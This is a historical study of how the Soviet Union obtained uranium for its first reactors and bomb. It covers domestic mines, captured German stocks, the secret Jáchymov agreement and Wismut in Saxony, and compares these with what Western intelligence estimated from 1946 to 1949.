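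The first two reactors needed about 196 tons of uranium between them. Combine No. 6 would have taken 28 years to produce that much at its 1946 rate of 7 tons a year, but three years at its 1947 rate of 66 tons. An inspector who saw only the 1946 accounts could have concluded that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb for decades unless it found another source of uranium.

Spending and staffing would have been a better guide to future output. The combine's budget rose from 196 million roubles in 1946 to 249 million in 1947. It employed 9,897 people in April 1947, nearly a quarter of the atomic administration's staff, and 21,120 by October 1949. Inspectors could have seen new shafts and housing well before the uranium appeared in the annual output.

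The reserve figure would also have gone out of date quickly. НП «Висмутяне» put the total supply from Soviet mines at 1,072 tons for 1946 to 1950. If that means recovered uranium, then at 56% recovery the miners must have dug up ore containing about 1,900 tons, well above the reserves known in January 1947. During the 1950s geologists began to search with radiation detectors on trains, aircraft and helicopters, and found much larger deposits in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. By the mid-1960s they expected Soviet reserves to reach 265,000 tons.

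### Which tons the 1946 accounts count

According to the Soviet documents that Ichikawa cites, the country obtained 100.8 tons of uranium (expressed as metal) in 1946, of which 62 tons came from abroad. That leaves 38.8 tons from Soviet mines. But the output of the individual enterprises adds up to only 20.4 tons, more than 18 tons below that figure. Combine No. 6 produced 7 tons, and the mines of Ukraine and the North Caucasus produced 13.4 tons.

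The 38.8 tons are most likely the uranium in the ore that miners dug, and the 20.4 tons what the plants recovered from it. The smaller figure is 53% of the larger one, close to the usual recovery rate. Ichikawa also reports that, up to the end of 1946, home-produced uranium covered less than half of F-1's needs, or less than about 23 tons. The 20.4 tons is within that limit, which 38.8 tons of recovered uranium would exceed.

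This explanation has a problem, though. The Ukrainian and North Caucasian mines supposedly produced 13.4 tons of uranium from 13,500 tons of ore, but at the 0.05% grade of the two Ukrainian mines, that much ore contains less than 7 tons. The North Caucasian ore may have been richer. But at 56% recovery, the average grade of all the ore would have to be about 0.18%, and НП «Висмутяне» gives a range of only 0.01 to 0.12% for Soviet ore. More likely, one of the tonnages is wrong. If the ore tonnage and the 0.05% grade are right, these mines produced about 4 tons and total home output was about 11 tons. It seems safest to put recovered home output in 1946 at between 11 and 20 tons.

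The 62 tons from abroad cannot include all the captured uranium, because the 1945 haul alone contained 220 tons. The report to Stalin had already counted that haul as uranium removed in 1945. The 62 tons therefore seem to be mostly new supplies, partly from mines in Saxony, Bohemia and Bulgaria, though they may include some captured material that arrived late. The 100.8 tons thus leaves out the largest stock the Soviet Union had at the end of 1946.

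Some of the figures for 1945 also seem to be mislabeled. Mellor reports that the NKVD counted 430 tons of "available ore" that spring. At Central Asian grades, 430 tons of mined ore would have held only about 300 kg of uranium, so the figure probably refers to uranium in explored deposits. Ichikawa quotes 471 tons of uranium mined in 1945, which cannot be domestic uranium output. At a grade of 0.07%, it would have required about 670,000 tons of ore, nearly four times what Combine No. 6 processed in 1947. The figure of 14.6 tons that НП «Висмутяне» gives for 1945 is much more believable, although it probably also refers to uranium in ore.

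Sushchina writes that the country had 13.1 tons of natural uranium ore in 1945, in waste heaps left from radium production at Taboshar. The figure makes sense only as the weight of the uranium in the heaps, since 13.1 tons of ore would have held about 9 kg of uranium. The heaps were a modest stock, but they were above ground, so a surveyor could have sampled them far more easily than a new deposit.

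| Date | Uranium, in tons | What the figure most likely counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1940 | 1.5 | Stocks available for research | Mellor |
| May 1945 | About 6 | Stocks available to Kurchatov, converted from oxide | Oleynikov |
| 1945 | 14.6 | Uranium in ore mined at home | НП «Висмутяне» |
| 1945 | 220 | Stocks removed from Germany and Czechoslovakia | НП «Висмутяне» |
| 1946 | 38.8 | Uranium in ore mined at home | Ichikawa |
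| 1946 | 11 to 20 | Uranium recovered at home | Calculated from Ichikawa |
| 1946 | 62 | New supplies from abroad | Ichikawa |
| January 1947 | 1,400 | Reserves in known Soviet deposits | Ichikawa |

### What the first reactors needed

Soviet planners needed about 200 tons of uranium metal for 1946 and 1947. By Oleynikov's figures, the production reactor took 150 tons of this, and F-1's 46 tons probably accounted for nearly all the rest. Ichikawa instead says that the 150 tons were for both reactors together. The uranium enrichment plant in the Urals would also need natural uranium, so 200 tons would not have covered the whole programme for long.

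By these figures, Germany supplied about 195 tons of uranium, just short of the 196 needed to load both reactors, though Oleynikov concludes that the seized uranium was enough to start them. Refining losses would have widened the gap, but the Czechoslovak consignment and the new supplies of 1946 more than covered it. Together with recovered home output, they brought the total to about 300 tons by the end of 1946, although some of the foreign material still had to be refined.

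The Soviet Union therefore probably had enough raw uranium for its first two reactors about two and a half years before it tested a bomb. It was still short of uranium for all later needs, including fresh fuel and the enrichment plant. According to Ichikawa, the supply for these became dependable in 1949.

Khariton later recalled Kurchatov's view that the German uranium had saved the project a year. НП «Висмутяне» quote Kurchatov as saying that 100 tons of it saved a year on the first reactor for producing plutonium. The estimate is plausible, because Soviet mines would hardly have yielded 196 tons of recovered uranium before 1948, and factories would still have had to turn it into metal. But new ore from abroad would have shortened the wait, so a year may be too high.

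The captured oxide did much less to solve the problem of making pure metal, which had begun separately. In January 1944 the ministry for non-ferrous metals ordered at least 500 kg of uranium metal by the end of the year, but according to Sushchina, chemists had produced only the first few kilograms by then. The order did not require a large new mine, because even the 10 tons of salts that Kurchatov considered hopelessly inadequate for a reactor would have contained several times 500 kg of uranium.

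The work moved to Plant No. 12 at Elektrostal, near Moscow, a former munitions factory with about 400 buildings and 4,500 employees. In 1945 the plant made its first kilogram of high-grade metal from captured German material. It also received Nikolaus Riehl, the Auer company's chief scientist, whom two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms had found in a village west of Berlin. Riehl reached Moscow in June 1945, but he and his colleagues spent much of that summer travelling the country looking for a factory site, even though the programme already had uranium for him to refine. The work sped up only after Hiroshima.

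F-1 also needed graphite, which had to be very pure, like the uranium metal. More ore would not have helped with that. The uranium accounts do not show how much time the engineers lost on graphite and how much on metal, but they do rule out a shortage of raw uranium as the main reason for F-1's timing after mid-1945. F-1 needed only about a fifth of the uranium that arrived that year, but it did not start until December 1946.

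## What the records show about East Germany and Czechoslovakia

When Stalin created Beria's Special Committee on 20 August 1945, he also ordered it to use uranium deposits abroad, "in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries", as НП «Висмутяне» quotes the decree. He did not name Germany, although Soviet geologists were already looking there. Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, later became the Soviet atomic programme's largest uranium supplier. An honest Soviet declaration in 1946 would have missed nearly all of Saxony's uranium, because the geologists had not found it yet.

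### Jáchymov and the secret agreement

In 1945 the obvious place to look for uranium was Jáchymov, a Bohemian mining town near the Saxon border. Marie and Pierre Curie had worked with pitchblende, a rich uranium mineral, from its mines. By the end of 1943 General Groves controlled two of the three known sources of uranium, in the Belgian Congo and Canada, while the third, Jáchymov, was in German hands. According to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, the Red Army occupied the mines in August 1945, just after the bombing of Hiroshima.

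Beria's officials inspected the mines the same month. Pavel Meshik, a counterintelligence general, and Semyon Aleksandrov, chief engineer of the NKVD's uranium department, studied the maps and accounts and went underground. They reported, as quoted by НП «Висмутяне», that the Germans had invested at least 2 million Reichsmarks since 1939 and left the mines in excellent condition. They also reported that the mines could produce 20 to 30 tons of uranium a year, two or three times what they were producing. This suggests an output of about 10 tons a year.

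In August, Meshik and Aleksandrov also found about 16 tons of rich ore and concentrate in store, containing about 6 tons of uranium. In October, five weeks before the two governments signed any treaty, the Czechoslovak side handed over the 37 tons of material, containing 24.7 tons of uranium, that went by truck through Dresden to Moscow. This material was two-thirds uranium by weight, compared with about 38% for the August find, so it probably came largely from stores the two men had not counted.

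The Soviet trade attaché in Prague, Bakulin, did most of the negotiating on the Soviet side. On 6 October he asked the prime minister, Zdeněk Fierlinger, whether the Soviet Union could take the leading role in mining, send its own specialists and be certain of getting all the ore. Moscow also proposed a joint-stock company. The Czechoslovak ministers refused, because they were nationalising industry at the time. As Zeman shows, the agreement of 23 November 1945 gave Moscow much the same control by other means:

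- The Soviet Union would be the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium for a long period.
- It would pay the cost of production plus a normal percentage of profit.
- A permanent commission, with two members from each government, would oversee the work.
- The Soviet side would fill the post of technical director and several other expert posts.

The agreement referred to ores "containing radium and other radioactive elements" and did not mention uranium. A supplementary protocol made it strictly confidential. Zeman suggests that the Soviets may have modelled the agreement on the one Belgium, Britain and the United States made in September 1944, which Soviet intelligence knew about. The Soviet Union and the West had therefore both secured foreign uranium by contract well before Baruch proposed international control of the world's supplies.

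### What Prague's leaders knew

The Soviet negotiators did not hide that they wanted the uranium for weapons. On 26 September Aleksandrov told the Czechoslovaks that it was not the Soviet Union that had declared the atomic bomb the weapon of the future. Fierlinger nevertheless told his senior ministers in November that the Soviets were especially interested in peaceful uses. One of his deputies, Jan Šrámek, probably confused uranium with radium and wanted to ensure a good price. President Edvard Beneš objected only to selling the Soviet Union the whole output. Fierlinger assured him that the deliveries were a matter of trust between allies, and added that Moscow might help Czechoslovakia gain territory along the border.

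According to Zeman, Czechoslovak politicians knew nothing of the uranium shortage that was holding up the Soviet project. They therefore underestimated their bargaining power, and even cooperative ministers in Prague could not have told inspectors about the shortage.

On 17 January 1946, Czechoslovakia's foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the first UN General Assembly in London that he hoped no Czechoslovak uranium would go into weapons of mass destruction. Reuters then reported that he had proposed international inspection of uranium mines. Fierlinger cabled the next day that the government could not be drawn into such discussions because it had obligations to the Soviet Union that had to stay secret. Masaryk offered to resign. He explained that a Reuters journalist had based the story on his chance remark that Jáchymov was under Czechoslovak rather than Russian control.

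Reports conflicted over whether Soviet troops had left the uranium mines at Jáchymov. The British consul in Karlovy Vary visited on 4 January and found the mines in Russian hands, with a garrison said to number about forty. The next day the Czechoslovak news agency announced that the Red Army had left and that the mines were again producing radium for medicine. In February the local postmaster wrote to his party's headquarters disputing that the troops had gone. In March Sir Charles Hambro, a British banker who had run wartime sabotage operations, asked whether he could export Jáchymov's uranium. Officials told him that the ore was not going abroad, although trucks had left for Moscow with ore five months earlier.

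Inspectors might thus have received false figures from Prague. They might also have found the mines' own records confusing. Zeman describes two managements, one Czechoslovak and one Soviet, that each tried to run the business and in 1948 could not agree on how to separate production costs from investment. In one month in the late summer of 1947, the mines met only 60% of their plan. They were also short of labour because the government was expelling the German population. In 1948, 3,563 of the 7,966 employees were German prisoners of war. From March 1949 the communist government also sent convicts. By January 1950 there were 3,980 of them, and 41.6% were political prisoners.

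### The search in Saxony

Across the border, miners had dug silver, cobalt, nickel and bismuth for centuries and occasionally found uranium. Vladimir Kreiter, a Soviet geologist, visited the old mining towns of Schneeberg and Johanngeorgenstadt in early August 1945. Aleksandrov came later that month with four colleagues, and Zavenyagin formed them into a uranium search party with the status of a military unit. They started in the archives of the mining academy at Freiberg and consulted German professors.

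Professor Schumacher thought there was little hope of finding significant amounts of uranium at Schneeberg and advised against even taking radiation measurements there. Professor Elsner agreed that Schneeberg's uranium was of interest only to mineralogists and students of how deposits form, but he contrasted the district with Johanngeorgenstadt, where some veins contained only uranium ore. The most negative German assessments therefore applied to Schneeberg rather than to Saxony as a whole.

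Aleksandrov's group put the reserves of the Ore Mountains, the range along the border, at 150 tons, which was one load for the later production reactor. The group still thought the area promising because uranium had turned up in several old mines near Jáchymov. On 14 September the Special Committee approved a proper search and gave Zavenyagin five days to assemble five specialists.

The survey party carried a portable radiation counter, the PSG-4, which nobody had used for prospecting before, so they had to develop a method as they went. Much of the work was in old tunnels with bad air and unstable roofs. According to НП «Висмутяне», the party surveyed 8,620 metres of tunnels, 3,450 metres of surface routes and 20 waste heaps, and took more than 300 samples. It counted only about 20 tons of uranium as ready to mine, 15 of them at Johanngeorgenstadt. On 1 December 1945 the Soviet teams began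 digging exploratory tunnels and keeping any uranium ore they found.

The government's first targets were modest. In April 1946 it asked the party to produce at least one ton of uranium that year while it explored. In October it set a target of 11 tons by the end of the year. The Soviet Union received 15.7 tons from Saxony in 1946. The Johanngeorgenstadt mines produced 7.6 tons of this, mostly from the Frisch Glück mine. НП «Висмутяне» labels the 7.6 tons as ore, but it must be uranium, since it forms part of the 15.7.

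These first shipments were rich lumps that miners could pick out by hand. Soviet geologists generally used "rich lumps" to mean ore with at least 3% uranium, so 15.7 tons of uranium would have come in no more than about 520 tons of ore. Central Asian miners, whose ore contained 0.07% uranium, had to dig more than 22,000 tons for the same amount. Inspectors could not have judged Saxon output from the weight of ore leaving the district without knowing its grade. They could have judged from the waste heaps how much digging was going on, but not how many rich lumps the miners had found.

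### From search party to Wismut

By late July 1946 the Soviet estimate of Saxon reserves had risen to 1,500 tons, and the government turned the exploration party into a mining administration. On 5 October it ordered a much faster expansion. It gave the job to Mikhail Maltsev, an NKVD general who had run the coal mines at Vorkuta in the Arctic. He received a brigade of 2,596 soldiers whose usual work was collecting captured equipment, and builders from the Moscow Metro came to sink shafts.

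On 10 May 1947 the government decided to convert the administration into a branch of a Soviet state company. On 26 May Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the Soviet commander in Germany, ordered the mines confiscated as part of Germany's reparations. Four days later the Soviet administration in Saxony transferred six groups of mines and an ore-processing plant to Soviet ownership. In June the company entered the commercial register in Aue under the name Wismut, the German for bismuth, with non-ferrous metals as its official business.

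НП «Висмутяне» attributes the hurry to the needs of the production reactor, and says the reactor's first load could not be ready before the beginning of 1948. That delay must have been largely in refining, because the Soviets probably already had the raw uranium. More Saxon ore would help mainly with later loads.

Wismut's growth depended on finding enough workers. НП «Висмутяне» puts the workforce at 941 in 1946, 32,000 in 1947 and 195,900 in 1950. The 1946 figure must come from before the winter, because one group of mines around Schneeberg and Oberschlema already had 2,300 workers that November and about 7,000 by February. About 30,000 Soviet soldiers also worked at the uranium enterprises at some point in the early years, in jobs that included guarding, driving and operating radiation counters.

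At first the Soviet authorities relied heavily on compulsion. НП «Висмутяне» cite an order of the Allied Control Council, the four-power body for occupied Germany, as the basis for conscripting miners from January 1946. If they are right, the Western allies had signed the order used to conscript labour for Soviet uranium mining. In April the labour exchange in Aue had to find 800 men. Thousands came to the mines over the following months, but some collected their ration cards and left a few days later with full rucksacks.

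The association is less convincing when it dismisses reports of forced labour as Western propaganda. Its members worked for Wismut or grew up around it, and their own history describes conscription. They point out that Wismut, unlike the Czechoslovak mines, used no convicts, and that a senior official's plan to send prisoners to Wismut was never carried out. But they also report that German prisoners of war in the Soviet Union could go home immediately if they agreed to work for Wismut, which left them little real choice.

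Better conditions gradually became more important. In April 1947 the Saxon trade unions sent Moscow a list of complaints about pay, leave, clothing and safety. Sokolovsky ordered improvements on 26 May, the same day as the confiscation. From November, underground workers earned 40% more than other miners in the zone, and surface workers earned 10 to 30% more. Workers who exceeded their quotas received extra food, including meat, butter and sugar, when many Germans were going hungry.

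Between 1947 and 1950 Wismut's workforce grew about sixfold and its uranium output about eightfold. More labour accounted for most of the growth, although output per worker also rose. In 1950 the company still employed about 160 people for every ton of uranium it delivered.

### Bulgaria and Poland

Soviet officials became interested in Bulgaria before the war ended. In February 1945 Soviet intelligence obtained documents showing that the Germans had mined high-quality uranium around Bukhovo. On 17 October, five weeks before the Czechoslovak agreement, the Soviet and Bulgarian governments agreed to set up a joint mining company, and the Soviet Union sent more than 300 specialists.

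The main prospect in Poland was Schmiedeberg, a Silesian mine that passed from Germany to Poland in 1945. A German textbook of 1941 had described it as very important for Germany's uranium and radium supply. But the mining engineer who examined it for the Soviet side reported that it was unlikely to become a source of uranium concentrate, though further digging might reveal new pockets of ore. German experts made the opposite mistake about Saxony at about the same time, underestimating its prospects.

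Brumme's *Uranium Mining in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Romania, Hungary and Poland 1945–1990* treats the mines of all five countries as part of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. But in the years before the first Soviet test, the large increase in supply came from the Saxon mines.

### Output by country

The figures below are all in tons of uranium metal, but some refer to uranium in ore and others to uranium that plants had recovered from it.

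| Country | Period | Uranium, in tons | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 14.6 | Probably uranium in ore mined | НП «Висмутяне» |
| Soviet Union | 1946 | 38.8 | Most likely uranium in ore mined; plants recovered 11 to 20 tons | Ichikawa; recovery calculated from the same source |
| Soviet Union | 1947 | 66 | Uranium recovered by Combine No. 6 alone | Shamberg |
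| Soviet Union | 1946–1950 | 1,072 | Total supply from Soviet mines, possibly recovered uranium | НП «Висмутяне» |
| East Germany | 1946 | 15.7 | Uranium in ore delivered | НП «Висмутяне» |
| East Germany | 1947 | 150.0 | Same | НП «Висмутяне» |
| East Germany | 1948 | 321.2 | Same | НП «Висмутяне» |
| East Germany | 1949 | 767.8 | Same | НП «Висмутяне» |
| East Germany | 1950 | 1,224.2 | Same | НП «Висмутяне» |
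| Czechoslovakia | 1945 | 24.7 | Uranium in stocks handed over, not a year's output | НП «Висмутяне» |
| Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland together | 1946 | Up to 46.3 | New foreign supplies, less the Saxon deliveries | Calculated from Ichikawa and НП «Висмутяне» |

The figure in the last row is the 62 tons that the Soviet Union obtained abroad in 1946 minus Saxony's 15.7 tons. It is an upper limit because the 62 tons may include captured material that arrived late. Jáchymov could have supplied 20 to 30 tons of it if the mines were working at full capacity. That would leave at least 16 tons for Bulgaria, Poland and late captures, so Bulgaria may well have supplied as much as Saxony that year.

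Foreign ore overtook domestic ore in 1946, when it made up 62 of the 100.8 tons in the Soviet accounts. Its lead is larger if the domestic figure includes only what Soviet plants recovered from the ore. Saxony still provided only about a quarter of the foreign supply that year.

It is harder to say when Saxony alone overtook the Soviet mines. In 1947 Saxony delivered ore containing 150 tons of uranium. At a grade of 0.07%, the ore that Combine No. 6 processed that year contained about 124 tons, and the Ukrainian and North Caucasian mines would have added to that. Saxon and Soviet output were therefore probably close that year. Saxony was clearly ahead over the five years to 1950, with 2,479 tons against at most about 1,900 in Soviet ore.

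НП «Висмутяне» credits Wismut with the main contribution to the uranium for the first Soviet bomb. The dates make this doubtful, since captured oxide had already met almost all the uranium needs of the first two reactors. By the end of 1947 Saxony had delivered ore containing 166 tons of uranium, before refining losses, and the production reactor started six months later. Some Saxon uranium may well have gone into its first load, but the large increase in Saxon deliveries came in 1949 and 1950, too late to have much effect on the date of the first test.

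### How 150 tons became 231,000

Wismut and its successor delivered 231,000 tons of uranium to the Soviet Union between 1946 and 1990, about 1,500 times the first Soviet estimate of Saxon reserves. The estimates rose quickly at first, but the highest one made by early 1947 was still less than 1% of the amount eventually delivered. All the estimates come from НП «Висмутяне».

| Date | Reserves, in tons of uranium | Area covered |
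|---|---|---|
| Summer 1945 | 150 | The Ore Mountains |
| 1946 | 300 | Johanngeorgenstadt and Schneeberg, only partly assessed |
| By late July 1946 | 1,500 | Johanngeorgenstadt, Schneeberg, Gottesberg and Breitenbrunn |
| February 1947 | 1,200 | Oberschlema 500, Frisch Glück 300, Annaberg 200, Schneeberg 150, old waste heaps 50 |

A government commission under the geologist Sergei Smirnov made the estimate of 300 tons and noted that the area could hold much more. The fall to 1,200 tons in February 1947 probably reflects a different list of places rather than a loss of confidence among the geologists. Roman Nifontov, the chief geologist, drew up the new list, which added Oberschlema and Annaberg but left out Gottesberg and Breitenbrunn.

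Geologists had understandably underestimated the district. Uranium occurred there in scattered pockets within narrow veins, so a tunnel could run close to a rich pocket without touching it. Earlier miners had followed the silver and cobalt, and some of the silver mines at Schneeberg went back to 1462. Many of the workings were abandoned, some of them flooded. The mines had no geological service of their own and no proper records of what the tunnels had passed through. A surface survey reveals little about such veins, and a reliable estimate requires drilling and new tunnels. There had been little exploratory drilling for uranium, and in October 1946 Moscow had to send for 20 drilling foremen from the Soviet coal industry.

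Geologists made the most important discovery in August 1946 at Oberschlema, next to Schneeberg, where they found a type of vein that was new to them, with rich ore and good prospects at depth. They had identified seven large veins by September and 57 by the end of 1947. By following these veins, they found Niederschlema-Alberoda, which turned out to be the largest uranium deposit of its kind in the world. Wismut's deepest shaft eventually reached about 1,800 metres.

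Schumacher and Elsner were partly right. At Schneeberg, further exploration did not confirm the reserves that Soviet geologists had expected in the upper levels, and Wismut had exhausted the deposit by 1958. But they were wrong to advise against a search that would have taken the geologists to nearby Oberschlema.

The comparison between 150 and 231,000 tons also somewhat exaggerates the error. The first figure covered the Ore Mountains, while the second includes Thuringia, farther west, where Wismut began intensive exploration only in 1949 and then found the large Ronneburg deposits. Even so, Wismut had delivered 2,479 tons by the end of 1950, almost all from the Ore Mountains. That five-year total was twice the reserves its geologists had known about in February 1947.

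### What Moscow could have declared in 1946

When Baruch presented the American plan in June 1946, an honest Soviet declaration of Saxon reserves would have been between 150 and 1,500 tons, depending on whether officials used the first estimate or the results that were just coming in. They could not have declared the new veins at Oberschlema, which nobody found until August, or the deposits at Niederschlema-Alberoda and Ronneburg. If inspectors had compared the figures with the professors' reports in Freiberg, they might have suspected the Soviet geologists of exaggerating.

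A declaration in early 1947 would have been more informative. Nifontov's estimate of 1,200 tons for Saxony nearly equalled the 1,400 tons of known reserves in the Soviet Union, and much of the Saxon ore was far richer. Inspectors who saw both figures would have realised that Saxony could matter as much as Central Asia. They would still have had no good way to predict that Saxony's output would rise from 16 to 768 tons within three years.

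Soviet planners could not have predicted future output either, so even their honest answers would have been guesses. According to НП «Висмутяне», they did not know how long the occupation would last, so they wanted as much uranium as possible without investing heavily. In the autumn of 1946, under Maltsev's predecessors, some shafts still had ladders instead of lifts, the drills had too little compressed air, and army officers who knew nothing about mining were in charge of mines.

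### Who could have let inspectors in

In Saxony the decision belonged to the Soviet Union as the occupying power, and Soviet border troops guarded the mines. In 1946 the old mines were still German property, and the German company Sachsenerz worked alongside the Soviet mining party, so an international agency could have argued that the mines' ore was German output. The confiscation of May 1947 largely removed that argument by transferring the mines and their uranium to a Soviet state company.

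After East Germany was founded in October 1949, the Soviet Union kept control of information about the country's uranium. Wismut remained wholly Soviet until the two countries turned it into a joint company at the end of 1953. Moscow did not tell the East German government how much uranium there was or how much Wismut was producing until April 1955. Before then, an East German minister who wanted to declare the figures honestly would not have known them.

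Czechoslovakia was a sovereign state and UN member, so it could have invited inspectors to Jáchymov, where a Czechoslovak national enterprise owned the mines. Poland, also a UN member, had the same right. Bulgaria was a defeated enemy state under Allied supervision until its 1947 peace treaty. It did not join the UN until 1955, so a treaty among UN members would not automatically have covered it.

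The secret agreement made it hard for Prague to use its right. Inspectors at Jáchymov would have met a Soviet technical director and asked where the ore was going, and a truthful answer would have broken the promise of confidentiality. The two Soviet members of the four-man commission could presumably also have objected to the visit. But Moscow could not have invoked the agreement at the UN to keep inspectors out without first making it public. Article 102 of the UN Charter, which came into force a month before the signing, requires members to register their treaties and bars governments from relying on unregistered ones before any UN body. Moscow would have had to press Prague privately, and Fierlinger's reaction to Masaryk's speech suggests that a little pressure would have been enough.

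## What American and British intelligence estimated

Without inspectors, American and British analysts estimated Soviet uranium from geological literature, trade records, intercepted letters and the accounts of Germans who had been to the Soviet Union. By July 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, which was nearly four years too late. The analysts had dated the first Soviet reactor at least six months too late and then added about three years for delays. Even their low estimates of Soviet uranium included enough for a bomb in 1949, though officials later blamed those estimates for the error.

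### The Trust's own survey

General Groves began surveying the world's uranium during the war under the code name Murray Hill Area. His staff read tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Groves used the results to decide which supplies the Trust should buy. The project was the closest anyone came to carrying out Baruch's raw-materials survey, although Groves's geologists could not visit Soviet mines.

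Groves (1945) summarised the findings on 3 December 1945 for Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, who chaired the committee above the Trust. His letter, which appears in the published American diplomatic records, divides the world's uranium by how soon anyone could use it:

- The Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium.
- Among large deposits of lower grade that companies could develop soon, the British Empire had 60%, in South Africa, and Sweden had 40%.
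- Some large low-grade deposits might become usable after ten years or more if nobody considered the cost. The United States and India had 35% of these, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the other 65%.

Groves called Soviet raw materials "far inferior" to the Trust's and thought they would probably be unavailable unless Moscow completely disregarded the cost. He still considered the Soviet Union and Sweden the only countries that might challenge the Trust's position in the near future. He warned that all his figures were rough.

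The condition about cost mattered because Stalin's government was willing to pay. Groves also wrote little in the letter about stocks. He assumed that an atomic project needed at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, but Soviet teams had already removed nearly twice that much uranium from Germany. Moscow had also secured Czechoslovakia's uranium output ten days before Groves signed the letter.

Groves's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied with his audience. Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves told a War Department meeting in September 1945 that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted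 in 1946 that it would take five years. Gordin notes that people with more secret information tended to predict later dates. He thinks this is partly because few outsiders knew how much of the world's uranium Groves controlled.

### The estimates of 1946 to 1948

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) made its first forecast of a Soviet atomic bomb on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of ORE 3/1, a paper on Soviet weapons. ORE expected a bomb to reach production between 1950 and 1953 and a stockpile to exist by 1956 (quoted in Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The paragraph contained no figure for Soviet uranium. The analysts based the forecast on what they knew of Soviet science and industry, the past work of Soviet and German scientists, and American experience, and described it as "at best educated guesswork".

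By the following summer they had more evidence. Many of the nuclear analysts had worked in the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, before moving to the new central intelligence organisation. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, by Lowenhaupt, who was one of them, quotes their summary of 1 June 1947. They estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They believed that its factories had made only enough metal for a very small pilot reactor, like the one Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. They thought the Soviets could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest, if they progressed as fast as the Americans had.

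The date follows from the American timetable. The United States took two years, seven months and two weeks from Fermi's first chain reaction, on 2 December 1942, to its first bomb test, on 16 July 1945. Adding the same period to 1 June 1947 gives the middle of January 1950.

On 15 December 1947 the CIA told congressional leaders that the Soviets were unlikely to have a bomb before 1953 and almost certain not to have one before 1951. It declined to name a probable date. Steury attributes the later dates to a belief that Western export controls were holding back the Soviet programme. Analysts judged in a March 1948 report that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment.

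The CIA gave President Truman a more exact forecast on 6 July 1948. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, wrote that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. He added that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. This may well be true, because the original Soviet plan called for a test that year.

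Hillenkoetter also reported that the CIA had raised earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves because of advice from geological consultants, further reading and reports from the field. It therefore expected more Soviet bombs, up to 20 by 1955 if the first came in 1953, or up to 50 if the first came in 1950. But it said nothing it had learned since December required it to change its argument about the date of the first bomb. The CIA evidently thought that extra uranium would let the Soviets build more bombs but not build the first one sooner.

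### The British forecast

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee came closer. Steury reports that on 23 July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, relying mainly on the shortage of uranium. In 1946 the committee had approved a report by its scientific and technical specialists, *Survey of Intelligence on Atomic Energy*, for the Chiefs of Staff. Sir John Anderson, who headed the British atomic effort, saw the report before the committee approved it.

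The two countries shared much of their intelligence, but the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 limited what the Americans could tell the British. In 1949 they jointly estimated Soviet mining and ore stocks, but the Americans did not share their calculations of how many bombs the uranium could yield. If the two countries also worked together on ore estimates in July 1948, they started from similar figures, and the gap of two and a half years between their forecasts probably reflects different views on how quickly the Soviets could turn ore into a bomb.

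### The last estimates before the test

On 1 July 1949 an interagency committee under the CIA completed its semi-annual estimate. R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, wrote in a covering note to the under secretary there that reliable intelligence now supported what had previously been educated guesses. The committee put accumulated Soviet stocks of uranium oxide at 1,325 to 2,150 tons and considered the lower figure the most probable. The range is equivalent to about 1,120 to 1,820 tons of uranium metal.

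The note breaks down annual output as follows. The Soviet row is the total minus the foreign supply.

| Source | Estimated output of oxide, tons a year | Equivalent in uranium metal, tons | Expected future of the mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony | 250 to 400 | 212 to 339 | Exhausted in about one year |
| Czechoslovakia | 200 to 250 | 170 to 212 | Exhausted between 1955 and 1957 |
| All foreign sources, including small amounts from Poland and Bulgaria | 470 to 700 | 399 to 594 | |
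| Soviet Union | 100 to 150 | 85 to 127 | |
| Total | 570 to 850 | 483 to 721 | Currently worked mines exhausted by 1957 |

The Saxon figure was reasonable for 1948 but less than half of what Wismut delivered in 1949. The forecast of exhaustion was much further off. The committee expected the Soviet Union to have obtained about 2,500 tons of metal in total by 1957. Given its most probable figure for stocks, this meant less than 1,400 more tons in eight years, but Wismut delivered 1,224 tons in 1950 alone.

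The committee's dates depended mainly on other evidence. It had proof of a large Soviet programme to produce heavy water, and had not heard even low-grade rumours that the Soviets were making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. If the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, the supply of heavy water would delay the bomb until at least mid-1951. But the committee could not rule out a graphite reactor, and it had evidence that the Soviets had completed a plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium. It therefore kept mid-1950 as the earliest possible date.

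The Soviets were making heavy water, but their first production reactor used graphite, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts. The CIA already had a clue, because Soviet specifications for materials used to make uranium metal required the extremely high purity that graphite reactors need. Heavy-water reactors tolerate more contamination. Lowenhaupt later found it odd that nobody had realized this. He supposed analysts had missed it because the Americans used very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor.

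On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, CIA analysts repeated their estimate that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable. They reported that the Soviets were developing ways to use low-grade ore but could not say on what scale. They still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date on 20 September, although an American weather plane had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. Burr (2009) gives this chronology in his introduction to the declassified papers.

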